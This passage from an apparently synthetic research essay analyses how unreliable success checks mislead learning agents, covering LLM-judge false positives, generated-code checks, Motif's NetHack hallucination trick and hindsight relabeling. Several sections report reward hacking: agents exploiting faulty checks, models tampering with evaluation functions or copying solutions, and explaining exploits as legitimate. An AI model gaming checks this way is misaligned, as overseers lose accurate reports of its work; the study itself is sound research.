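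| 10% | 17% | 53% | 32–74% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 4–20% |

In the last row, ten of every 1,000 attempts succeed, and the check accepts nine of them. It also accepts 89 of the 990 failures, so the log records 98 goals as achieved when only nine were. The check is as accurate as it was in the first row, but it has far more failures to judge.

The 56% in the first row is the share of successes in the audited episodes. An agent that explores will often be in one of the lower rows, because it is supposed to try things it can't yet do. Voyager's curriculum, for example, proposes harder tasks as the agent progresses. For an impossible goal, such as most of those that IMAGINE wrote for itself, $s$ is zero and every acceptance is false. In a log of achieved goals, the entries for the hardest goals are therefore the most likely to be wrong.

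Repeated attempts make a false acceptance more likely. If the agent fails at the same goal $k$ times and the check's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is $1-(1-\alpha)^k$. With $\alpha$ at 9%, that is 61% after ten attempts and about 90% after 25. The errors may well not be independent, because LMA3 runs its check at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, so an identical transcript will usually get an identical verdict. If the errors depend mainly on the goal, the check will accept some unreached goals almost every time and others almost never. One false acceptance can have lasting effects, because LMA3 keeps the shortest accepted sequence of commands for each label.

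The check's errors also distort reported success rates. An agent that never succeeds would still have a reported success rate of 9%. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for this by solving for $s$:

$$s=\frac{p_C-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

where $p_C$ is the share of attempts that the check accepts. A reported rate of 17% becomes a true rate of about 10%, and a reported rate of 9% becomes zero. This affects some of LMA3's own results. Colas and colleagues used the language-model check to measure how well agents had mastered the goals they discovered, so the low end of that scale is hard to interpret. They also tested the agents on 69 goals that they had written by hand, with a hard-coded reward function for each, and those results don't depend on the language model's judgment.

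The rarer success is, the more accurate the check has to be. If the check is wrong 1% of the time in each direction and 1% of attempts succeed, only half of the accepted labels are true. To make 90% of them true, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.1%. When an audit finds no errors in $n$ cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is still about $3/n$, so confirming a rate of 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 failed episodes with no false acceptances. LMA3's audit had 44 failed episodes. VLAW tuned its video judge on 40 attempts, and even if all of these had been failures and the judge had rejected every one, its false positive rate could still have been as high as 7%.

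Requiring two checks to agree takes less work. If 1% of attempts succeed and two independent checks each err 9% of the time, requiring both to agree raises the share of accepted labels that are true from 9% to 51%, but rejects 17% of real successes. This gain depends on the checks failing for different reasons. LMA3 checks its after-the-fact descriptions to guard against invented events, but it uses the same language model that wrote them, which may well misread the same line again.

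### Checks that a language model writes as code

OMNI-EPIC goes further than the other systems in turning goals into programs. A language model invents a task for a simulated R2D2 robot, which can drive, turn and jump. With another prompt, a language model translates the task into a Python program that contains the objects, the reward function and a separate success check. A reinforcement-learning agent trains on the reward for two million steps, and the success check then determines whether the system records the task as learned.

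Faldor and colleagues keep the reward separate from the success check. For "run forward", the reward might depend on speed and on how closely the leg movements resemble running, while the check tests only whether the robot has passed a certain point. They argue that the check is harder to exploit because the agent doesn't train on it. That is true within a single task, but the check also affects later tasks. The model uses tasks recorded as learned as examples when it invents new ones, and the agent usually starts each new task with a policy from a similar one that it has supposedly mastered.

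Faldor and colleagues also tried a vision-language model as the judge, giving it one snapshot per second, the task description and the environment code. After preliminary tests, they concluded that such models were not yet accurate enough and used generated code instead, though they expected the models to improve. They didn't publish error rates for these tests. The prompt may have been part of the problem, since it told the model to "make an educated guess" when unsure and, in the next line, to answer that the robot had failed.

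Faldor and colleagues then had fifty participants watch videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and judge whether it had succeeded. The participants agreed with the code 72.7% of the time. The paper doesn't separate the disagreements into false positives and false negatives, and some may come from participants' mistakes or ambiguous descriptions. Chance could also account for much of the agreement. In the run that the paper presents in detail, the code accepted 16 of the 22 tasks on which the agent trained, and two judges who each accepted that share at random would agree about 60% of the time.

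The printed code shows how a check can be looser than its label. These four checks come from the same run:

| Task | What the code tests | What could pass without success |
|---|---|---|
| Push a cube into a target zone | Whether the robot is inside the zone | The robot drives in and leaves the cube behind |
| Push a domino to start a chain reaction | Whether at least one of ten dominoes is moving downward | One domino tips and the rest stay up |
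| Knock over a tower of ten blocks until none are stacked | Whether the highest and lowest blocks differ in height by at most one block | Some blocks remain stacked two high, right at the limit |
| Push a box against a wall, climb onto it and jump onto the wall | Whether the robot is touching the wall | The robot drives around the box and bumps into the wall |

In the cube task, the error is a programming mistake. The result is named for the cube's distance from the zone, but the function measures distance from the robot. In the wall task, the code counts any contact as being "on top of". The box is one meter wide on a platform ten meters wide, so the robot has plenty of room to avoid it. The reward function uses the same contact test, so training also rewards the robot for bumping into the wall.

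The domino check is probably less harmful than it looks. The dominoes are four meters tall and three meters apart, so one that falls forward will hit the next. The tower check can also reject a goal that was reached. If a block falls off the platform, the height difference keeps growing, and the check reports failure even if the robot has completely destroyed the tower.

A different kind of mismatch appears in a task from another run, in which Faldor and colleagues generated tasks without training agents on them. The robot has to clear a construction site by putting bricks, metal and wood into the correct bins. In the code, the bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them, and a brick counts as placed once it has touched the robot and then its bin. In the earlier notation, $M_g$ is empty for this label, because no behavior could achieve the goal as a reader would understand it, but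 $C_g$ contains some episodes.

These examples don't give an error rate for generated checks in general, but they do show a practical advantage of code. Anyone who can read Python can find a mismatch between the label and the check before the agent runs, and can fix it for every future episode. With a language model as the judge, there is no line to correct, and finding its mistakes requires people to label episodes. But a faulty program makes the same mistake every time, so an agent that bumps into the wall will pass on every attempt. The averages in the LMA3 calculation don't describe such a check very well, because its false positive rate for a given goal can be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on what the agent does when it fails.

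### Gemini as judge of its own tasks

*SIMA 2* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays 3D video games from the screen, with a keyboard and mouse. For ordinary evaluation, the team used three methods, depending on what each game allowed. In its research environments, programs read the true state of the world. In commercial games, programs looked for on-screen text, such as a message confirming an event. Where neither method worked, people watched the videos, and the team collected five ratings per video because raters sometimes disagree.

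The team also tightened the checks that rely on on-screen text. For many tasks, the text now has to stay on screen for several seconds, and in some, the agent may perform only a limited number of actions after completing the task. Both changes make it harder for an agent to pass by accidentally opening the right menu on its way to something else. The checks now come closer to testing whether the agent was pursuing the goal, although an agent that happens to stop in the right place would still pass.

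None of these methods can cover goals that a model invents during play. The self-improvement experiments therefore use two instances of Gemini, Google's family of multimodal models. One proposes tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current situation. The other watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, based partly on whether the agent completed the task and partly on whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success, and the agent trains on the scored attempts.

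The team adjusted the scoring prompt until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of paired attempts. This is a weaker test than LMA3's audit, because a judge can rank two attempts correctly without knowing whether either succeeded. If the agent walks toward the campfire in one video and wanders off in the other, people and Gemini will both prefer the first, but the fire may still be burning in both. The report doesn't give a false positive rate for the threshold of 50. The threshold is also harder to interpret because the score combines completion and efficiency, so a direct attempt that stops just short of the goal could score higher than a clumsy one that reaches it.

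The team first ran the process on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a game the agent had not trained on. At the start, the agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same Gemini-based judge produced both the training signal and these scores, so part of the gain could come from the agent learning what this judge rewards. That could also explain why its average was higher than the human players', but so could the agent wasting fewer movements than a person.

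The task setter, the agent and the judge may also share mistakes, because all three use Gemini (the agent is a fine-tuned version). If Gemini is wrong about what a rain collector looks like in ASKA, the task setter may ask for one that isn't there, the agent may walk to the wrong object and the judge may accept the attempt.

Evidence from outside this loop suggests that the training worked. When people guided the trained agent through the game's technology tree, the sequence of things a player has to build to progress, it got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether a player can build a shelter, so this result can't be an artifact of Gemini's scores. Gemini could still have judged many individual tasks wrongly.

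## What does a policy learn when the success check can be satisfied by a shortcut?

An audit like LMA3's measures how often a check misjudges the episodes an agent produces at one point in time, but training then changes which episodes the agent produces. A policy rewarded for a failed attempt will make that kind of attempt more often. A rare false positive can therefore become the policy's usual result, even though the check stays the same.

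### How a 2% error rate grows

Suppose an agent practices "put the knife in the drawer". At first, it succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the check accepts 90% of these. In another 2%, it holds the knife over the open drawer, which the check always accepts. In the other 97%, it does something irrelevant, which the check always rejects. The check accepts 2 of every 99 failures, so its false positive rate is about 2%, much lower than the 9% in LMA3's audit.

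In this model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by $1+a$, where $a$ is the rate at which the check accepts that kind, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The model is much cruder than real reinforcement learning, but it has the relevant property that accepted behavior becomes more common.

| Rounds of training | Knife in the drawer | Knife held over the drawer | Something else | Success rate according to the check | False positive rate |
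|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 13% | 34% | 52% | 46% | 40% |
| 10 | 22% | 74% | 4% | 94% | 95% |
| 20 | 15% | 85% | under 0.1% | 98% | over 99.9% |

After ten rounds, the check passes 94% of attempts, but the knife ends up in the drawer in only 22%. The false positive rate has risen from 2% to 95% because nearly all the remaining failures are of the one kind that the check accepts.

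If the check instead accepts 2% of failures at random, whatever the agent did, the same calculation gives 84% real successes after ten rounds and over 99.9% after 20. An audit before training would find the same error rate in both cases.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy success checks, also finds from experiments on language models that the harm from a noisy check depends less on its error rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. Random errors mostly delay learning, while false positives that a policy can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse.

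The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains why random errors are fairly harmless. It describes a check by Youden's index, $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, the rate at which the check accepts successes minus the rate at which it accepts failures. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out during training, and when it is negative, they take over. At the start of the knife example, $J$ is $0.90 - 0.02 = 0.88$, which suggests that training should work. But the $0.02$ is an average over all failures, and the check always accepts the shortcut, so for the shortcut alone the difference is $0.90 - 1.00 = -0.10$.

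A shortcut can also cause problems even if the check accepts it less often than a real success. Putting the knife in the drawer started out half as common as the shortcut. If the check accepted the shortcut 80% of the time, putting the knife in the drawer would eventually dominate, but it would take about 13 rounds just to become as common as the shortcut.

### Hallucinating the Oracle in NetHack

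NetHack is a dungeon game in which letters and symbols on the screen stand for the player, objects and monsters. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used it to train agents on a reward derived from a language model's preferences. The game shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers gave 500,000 pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which message in each pair reflected better play. They used the answers to train a network that assigns a score $r_\phi(m)$ to each message $m$. The agent then received the reward

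$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\frac{\mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m)\ge\epsilon]\;r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median score, so the lower half of messages gets no reward. $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. With $\beta = 3$, the reward for a message is an eighth as large the second time it appears.

The goal came from the NetHack Learning Environment, a collection of research tasks built on the game. Llama 2 didn't suggest goals or choose actions. In the hardest task the researchers tried, the agent must find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and the environment gives a reward only when the agent stands near the Oracle. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards succeeded about 30% of the time.

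However, this agent almost never went beyond the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. It survives, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate. While this lasts, the game displays monsters as other creatures.
3. It finds another monster and stands next to it without attacking.
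4. The monster's appearance keeps changing until the game displays it as the Oracle. The success check looks for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so it declares the task complete.

When one of the two lead authors described this online, a reader who knew NetHack doubted the odds. The game has about 385 types of monster, so if the hallucinated appearance is random, the chance of seeing the Oracle after it changes $n$ times is $1-(384/385)^n$. Reaching 30% takes 137 changes. The reader argued that a beginner's character was unlikely to survive 137 turns next to a hostile monster, and wondered whether the check accepted any character with the Oracle's "@" symbol, including shopkeepers.

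After looking more closely at the agent's behavior, the author replied that the check does test for the Oracle specifically. Pressing "Enter" changes the monster's hallucinated appearance without advancing the game's clock, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. The agent can stand beside it and keep pressing the key until it looks like the Oracle. Under the reader's assumed odds, 267 presses would give a 50% chance of this. The paper had described the agent's survival as a matter of luck, so researchers who had watched the behavior had missed part of how it worked.

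### Two rewards that seemed harmless alone

Agents trained on only one of the two rewards did not do this. With the Llama 2 reward alone, the agent played cautiously, killing monsters, gaining experience and staying alive longer than an agent trained on the game score. With the task reward alone, it made no meaningful progress toward the Oracle and didn't discover the hallucination trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that rewards that produce acceptable behavior on their own produce unacceptable behavior when combined.

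The check for the Oracle was faulty even before the two rewards were combined, because it would have accepted a hallucinated Oracle from any agent. An agent trained only on the task reward behaved acceptably because it wasn't skilled enough to reach either the Oracle or the shortcut. Adding the Llama 2 reward gave the agent the missing skills. It may also have nudged the agent toward the shortcut, since the messages it scores highest include announcements of kills and prompts to eat a corpse. A check that appears sound with a weak agent may therefore fail with a stronger one.

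The researchers then changed the check so that success counted only when the agent was not hallucinating. An agent trained on both rewards still solved this version, though less often. It could therefore learn the intended task to some extent, but had learned the shortcut when the check allowed it.

The wording of the prompt to Llama 2 also affected what the agent learned. The researchers wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, which called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which one showed improvement, and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. With this prompt, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the Oracle, even though the task and the faulty check were the same. The rewording changed some of Llama 2's preferences and therefore the reward, which led the policy to a different solution. It would be hard to predict from the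 prompts alone which one would produce the shortcut.

On the task of maximizing the game score, the two prompts performed about the same. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that this task is less sensitive to the prompt because many different behaviors can achieve it. But agents can take a shortcut to a higher score by killing their pet, which earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters they could score from. Agents trained on the score did this in 99.4% of episodes, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the Llama 2 reward. In this case, the language model's preferences made the behavior more like what a person would expect.

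### What carries over to goals an agent sets itself

People set the Oracle task and wrote its check, so Motif isn't an example of an agent failing at its own goal. But the same problem can occur with self-chosen goals, because their checks also rely on a representation of the world, such as a caption, a transcript or a video. If the agent can change the representation without changing the facts it is supposed to reflect, it may learn to do so during training. For example, an agent that controls its camera could mislead a judge that sees only the camera's video. A transcript generated by the game, like LMA3's, is harder to manipulate.

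Another experiment in the Motif paper comes closer to self-written goals. The researchers added a sentence describing a goal to Llama 2's prompt and turned the model's preferences into a reward. The added sentences changed behavior in the intended direction. "Prefer agents that maximize their gold" led to 106% more gold than a prompt with no goal, and a sentence about combat led to 150% more kills.

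The rewards also favored messages that the sentences don't describe. The gold reward ranked "You hear someone counting money" much higher than the prompt that named no goal did, although hearing money doesn't make the agent richer. The combat reward raised the ranking of "Really attack the little dog?", which the game asks before the player confirms an attack on their own pet. An agent could therefore collect the reward and then answer no. The researchers didn't report that any agent did so, and the count in the formula limits how much it could gain. Someone who read only "engage in combat" would not expect a reward for attacking a pet or for declining to attack it.

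An autotelic agent that practices many goals trains less on each goal than Motif does, so it has less opportunity to find a shortcut as elaborate as the hallucination routine. But its behavior may never be inspected as closely. Klissarov and colleagues examined one policy for one task because its success surprised them, and nobody could do the same for each of LMA3's 9,000 labels. LMA3 also keeps the shortest accepted sequence for each label, so an accepted episode in which the agent skipped a step will usually replace the correct one.

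### Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

Motif is a single case. Other researchers have introduced errors into rewards on purpose to measure the effect on learning.

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to move to a target position. In one condition they randomly changed some "not reached" rewards to "reached" (false positives), and in another they changed some "reached" rewards to "not reached" (false negatives). The arm learned the task even at a very high false negative rate, but its performance dropped sharply as the false positive rate increased. Their explanation is that an agent that misses a reward at one successful position can still earn it at another, while a false reward draws the agent toward a place it shouldn't go.

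These errors were random, so by the reasoning above they should mostly have slowed learning. But when the arm is rarely at its target, equal error rates produce many more false positives than false negatives. If the arm is at its target on one step in 100, a 10% false positive rate produces about ten false rewards for every real one, while a 10% false negative rate removes only one real reward in ten. The arm was rarely at its target, which probably explains part of the difference between the two conditions.

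Based on this result, Lin and colleagues used a reward that counts a goal as reached only when the agent's observation matches the goal observation exactly. This produces no false positives, but it rejects almost every real success because two camera images are almost never identical. To give the agent successes to learn from, the method stores some experience with the observation the agent actually reached as the goal. The robot learned to push a rope into a given shape about as well as one rewarded using the simulator's true state.

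In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) studied an error that is closer to a shortcut. They used three rooms from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent has to complete a long series of steps before it earns any points. In one room, it has to climb down a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, jump to a rope, avoid a rolling skull, fetch a key and return to a locked door. The researchers rewarded agents for following written instructions taken from game forums. All the agents in the table below also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The learning score is higher when an agent starts winning earlier and wins more often.

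| Reward for following instructions | Success rate | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Full matches only, in the right order | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also half a reward for partial matches, in the right order | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Partial matches accepted, in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |
| A trained model decides what matches | 16.7% | 0.069 |

The first four rows use simulated rewards or none, so the researchers knew which errors each contained. The last row uses a real model trained on 5,000 annotated clips from the game. In the row where the order of the instructions didn't matter, the agent kept trying to carry out the last one, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key.

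Following every instruction still earned the most total reward, so in theory the agents should eventually have learned to do it. In the knife example, the agent learned the shortcut because the check accepted it more often than the intended action. Here the false rewards were smaller or easier to get, and the agents found them early, stopped exploring and got stuck.

### A check that was 98% right on recorded episodes

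*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, by the same three researchers and a fourth, continues this work. It repeats the simulated results from Montezuma's Revenge with identical numbers, so the two papers provide only one experiment on this point. Its new experiments concern reward models that compare video with text.

These models gave high scores even when the researchers altered an episode or its instruction so that the two no longer matched, for example by playing the video backward or adding "do not" to the instruction. The researchers had used similar mismatched pairs as negative examples in training.

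They then trained agents with the models. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards over large areas of the room, including for falling off cliffs. The system made this easier by adding up the similarity scores for the current instruction and moving on to the next one when the total reached 2.0. Four moments with a similarity of 0.5 would therefore count as completing an instruction the agent had never carried out.

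The results in Crafter, the game that ELLM also used, show how little an audit before training can reveal. On held-out recordings, one of the reward models had a precision of 98%, so only about 2% of the rewards it gave were false. Agents trained with it scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for agents with no instruction reward and 19.7 for agents with a bonus for novelty. The researchers attribute the low score to false positives in situations that the expert players' recordings didn't cover. The fixed list of instructions they gave the agent for mining a diamond also contributed. It didn't allow for events such as a zombie attack, so an agent that followed it perfectly might still have done badly.

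The paper also compares the two kinds of error directly. One condition creates false negatives by removing the reward from some of the correct places, and the other creates false positives by adding small rewards to a share of the map. False positives did more harm. As in the robot experiment, though, the amounts of error aren't really comparable, because 10% of a map contains many more places than 10% of a short list of subgoals. Both studies support the claim that false positives are worse in practice, when most of what an agent does is wrong, but neither shows that a single false positive is worse than a single false negative.

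The proposed remedy, called BiMI, has two parts. The agent gets a one-time reward when the similarity between its episode $\tau$ and the instruction $l$ exceeds a strict threshold $\hat q$, and the reward is smaller if that instruction has been triggering often:

$$r(\tau,l)=\max\big(\mathbb{1}[p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q]-p(l),\;0\big)$$

Here $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity, and $p(l)$ is the share of steps on which the instruction passed the threshold under the previous version of the policy. If "climb down the ladder" passed on 60% of steps, its reward would now be only 0.4. This counteracts the amplification in the knife example, because the reward for a shortcut falls as the policy uses it more.

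In Minigrid, a set of simple navigation puzzles, BiMI tripled the score with one reward model and raised it by 74% with the other. In Montezuma's Revenge, the gains were 14% and 4%. In Crafter, BiMI lowered the scores by 15% and 12%, because an agent there has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI treated the repeated success as a sign of error. The same problem would arise with any goal an autotelic agent had mastered. If the success check often accepts the agent's attempts, the agent may have become good at the goal or found a shortcut, and the acceptance rate alone can't show which.

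### Why ELLM's exploration survived

Du and colleagues found that ELLM still explored well when its captioner confused some achievements with others. This seems to contradict the experiments above, but their experiments differ from those in several ways.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang and colleagues suggest that false positives matter less when the agent has fewer actions to choose from. Their example is ELLM, which Du and colleagues tested in a modified version of Crafter with simplified observations and ready-made actions. Huang and colleagues report that in the original Crafter, the ELLM agent did no better than agents rewarded only for exploration. But they tested a variant of ELLM that followed preset instructions, so their result doesn't show how the original method, with goals suggested by a language model, would perform there.

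The measure of success matters at least as much. ELLM's exploration score counts any achievement, whichever label earned the reward, and because each goal is rewarded only once per episode, the agent has a reason to try something else. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to do specific things in a specific order, and a false reward for one step keeps it from reaching the next. So false positives may do little harm to an agent's general skills and still make its labels unreliable. For a reader who wants to know what the agent did under a particular label, false positives matter as they do in Montezuma's Revenge.

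### Agents and checks written by language models

Since 2025, most research on this problem has been on language models that learn to write code or solve math problems. Their training often relies on checks that other models wrote, because people can't write enough of them. This resembles an autotelic agent's situation, except that the language models are usually given their tasks.

Checks written by models can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) warns that generated tests often break the rules of the problem, and that faulty code can pass when the tests cover too few cases. It addresses this by collecting many faulty programs and keeping tests that catch different ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that language-model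 judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which examines rewards for coding agents, distinguishes two kinds of false positive. In the passive kind, the tests miss a case that the code happens to get wrong. In reward hacking, the agent actively exploits a leak, for example by finding the official solution on the internet and copying it. Copying the solution may even make a label such as "fix the bug" true, although the agent did not solve the problem itself.

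In some systems, the same model writes both the code and the tests. *Code-A1* (2026) describes this as self-play, in which the model improves in both roles without supervision. This setup is the closest parallel to an agent that sets its own goal and success check. It also creates a new shortcut, since a model rewarded for passing its own tests could write easier ones. *Code-A1* instead trains two models against each other, one to write code and one to write tests, which gives the test writer an incentive to find mistakes.

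According to *Checking the Checkers*, learned and self-generated checks lose accuracy as the policy changes, and models use shortcuts more often after longer reinforcement learning. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies it covers that train a policy used Qwen models, few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Larger models with more tools might find more shortcuts, or their developers might have trained them to avoid shortcuts.

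Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks with built-in opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function used in the evaluation. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both models date from 2025, and the benchmark set the tasks, so these rates don't carry over directly to newer models or self-written goals.

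Thaman also found that in 72% of the episodes with an exploit, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, and he suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An observer who labels goals by reading the text next to the behavior might accept the shortcut as an honest attempt. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find. An agent that keeps choosing goals just beyond its current ability would spend much of its time on such tasks.

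## What does relabeling past behavior in hindsight do to the meaning of a label?

An agent that sets out to slice a potato but only manages to open the fridge can still learn from the episode by storing it as a successful attempt at "open the fridge". In this process, called hindsight relabeling, the new goal label describes what the agent did rather than what it was trying to do. The new label is stored in the same memory as labels written before an episode, and in the same kind of English.

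### Why agents relabel their failures

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the technique for robotic tasks in 2017 under the name hindsight experience replay. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, describe it formally. Each goal $g$ has a test $f_g$, which returns 1 for a state that satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. If the agent misses $g$, the test returns 0 for every state in the episode, so the episode contains no reward. A relabeling function $m$ then picks a different goal that the final state $s_T$ does satisfy:

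$$g' = m(s_T), \qquad f_{g'}(s_T)=1$$

The agent stores the same actions under $g'$, this time with a reward. The behavior hasn't changed, only its name.

Agents need relabeling because early attempts at hard goals almost never succeed. Teodorescu and colleagues let a random agent act for 800,000 steps in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text game with simulated physics. The agent produced an open, empty freezer 4,975 times and a running sink with water in it 68 times, but it never reached the harder goals, which involve freezing or boiling water. An agent that learned only from the goals it aimed at scored 4.18 on the researchers' test goals, while one that also learned from relabeled episodes scored 71.89. Some of that difference may come from a memory that replays rare successes more often, which the agent without relabeling also lacked.

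An accurate hindsight label guarantees an outcome match, because the relabeler chose it to fit what happened. It gives no evidence of a pursuit match, and it can hide one. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The agent was told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It put a mug "in/on" the fridge, in the game's wording, and the relabeler wrote "put a mug on a fridge". The agent was probably trying to cool the mug, but a person who read only the new label would not learn that.

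### The door that sometimes opens by itself

Relabeling can also teach an agent to reach a goal badly. Suppose an agent stands in front of a door with a lever. Out of habit, it waits in 90% of episodes and pulls the lever in 10%. The door opens after 10% of the waits, perhaps because someone else comes through, and after 50% of the pulls. This is what happens in 1,000 episodes:

| Action | Episodes | Door opens | Share of all openings |
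|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 900 | 90 | 64% |
| Pull | 100 | 50 | 36% |

The relabeler stores all 140 openings under "open the door", and each label is true. But an agent that learns by imitation, copying the actions in these 140 episodes, will wait 64% of the time when its goal is "open the door", although pulling is five times as likely to work.

In general, an agent that perfectly imitates relabeled episodes takes action $a$ with probability

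$$\pi_H(a\mid g')=\frac{\pi(a)\,P(g'\mid a)}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,P(g'\mid b)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is how often the agent used to take the action and $P(g'\mid a)$ is how often the action leads to the goal. The result mixes how well an action works with how habitual it was. For this agent, "open the door" roughly means "do what you were usually doing when the door opened".

The imitating agent still does better than the one it copied. It succeeds 24% of the time instead of 14%, though always pulling would succeed 50% of the time. In a one-step problem like this, a round of copying cannot lower the success rate, because it shifts the agent toward actions that succeed more often. If the agent keeps practicing "open the door", relabeling the results and copying them, each round multiplies the odds of pulling by five. The share of pulls rises from 10% to 36%, 74% and 93% after one, two and three rounds,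 and the bias soon disappears.

That recovery depends on the agent practicing this particular goal. An autotelic agent practices many goals, and the door may open mostly while it is pursuing others. Suppose only one episode in ten aims at the door, and in the others the agent keeps waiting 90% of the time. The agent copies every episode in which the door opened, so it learns mostly from accidental openings. The share of pulls settles at about 44%, no matter how long training continues.

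Li and colleagues prove a bound that contains this bias as a separate term. They compare the trained agent $\pi_\theta$ with an expert $\pi^*$ and with the "hindsight expert" $\pi_H$, the policy that would result from copying the relabeled episodes perfectly. Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the average distance between the action probabilities of the agent and the expert, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before a last simplification, their proof gives

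$$\Delta(\theta)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_E}+C_T\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_H}+C_T\,\delta_E,\qquad C_T=2(T-1)$$

Here $D_E$ measures how poorly the agent fits the expert's behavior, and $D_H$ how poorly it fits the relabeled episodes. The factor $\kappa$ is large when the expert often visits situations that are rare in the relabeled episodes. $T$ is the maximum number of steps, and $\delta_E$ is the distance between the hindsight expert and the real one. At the door, where an expert would always pull, $\delta_E$ is 0.64. Training longer on the same relabeled episodes reduces $D_H$ but does not change $\delta_E$.

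This theorem gives an upper bound on the gap, so it doesn't prove that an agent trained on relabeled episodes must be biased. The bound is also very loose. Episodes in the ALFWorld experiments last up to 40 steps, so $C_T$ is 78. Since $\Delta(\theta)$ can't exceed 1, the bound is informative there only if $\delta_E$ is below about 1.3%. It is mainly useful for showing which quantities a better method should try to reduce.

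The experiments give more direct evidence that copying relabeled episodes can go wrong. Li and colleagues call their method Hindsight Supervised Learning. A large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, relabels the episodes of a much smaller one, Llama-3.2-1B, which then learns to imitate them alongside correct demonstrations. The large model also marks which actions in each episode were relevant to the new goal, and training ignores the rest. The researchers tested the method with and without this masking, using 800 demonstrations:

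| Training | Tasks solved in familiar rooms | Tasks solved in new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| Plus relabeled episodes, all actions copied | 62.9% | 58.2% |
| Plus relabeled episodes, irrelevant actions masked | 85.0% | 83.6% |

Without masking, the relabeled episodes barely helped. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent with little training wanders back and forth a lot, and that copying the wandering doesn't help it reach the new goal. With more than 3,200 demonstrations, masking made much less difference. Masking probably helps less with luck than with detours, because a model that reads "you wait" followed by "the door opens" could easily mark the waiting as relevant.

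### Learning values instead of copying

Other agents learn the value of each action instead of copying actions. The value $Q(s,a,g)$ is the reward the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$ with goal $g$, and the agent favors the actions with the highest values. With accurate estimates, the agent at the door would value waiting at 0.1 and pulling at 0.5, so it would pull even if it had rarely done so before.

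Accurate estimates require failures as well as successes, however, and hindsight relabeling adds only successes. Suppose the agent aims at the door in 100 episodes, waiting in 90 of them and pulling in 10. In 900 further episodes it has other goals and always waits. The relabeler then adds the 90 of those in which the door happened to open:

| | Wait | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Openings in episodes aimed at the door | 9 of 90 | 5 of 10 |
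| Relabeled episodes, all of them openings | 90 of 90 | none |
| Success rate in the agent's memory | 99 of 180 (55%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| True success rate | 10% | 50% |

Waiting now looks slightly better than pulling, so an agent that learns values from this memory would also wait. The error disappears if the agent stores the other 810 waits under the same label as failures, which brings the estimate for waiting back to 10%. The error comes from selecting episodes by their outcome, and it occurs only when outcomes involve chance. In a world like LMA3's kitchen, which always starts in the same state and follows fixed rules, a sequence of commands that opened a door once will open it every time.

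Several systems include failures in training. When the ScienceWorld agent replays a goal, it is equally likely to draw an episode that achieved the goal or one that did not. IMAGINE also learns from failures.

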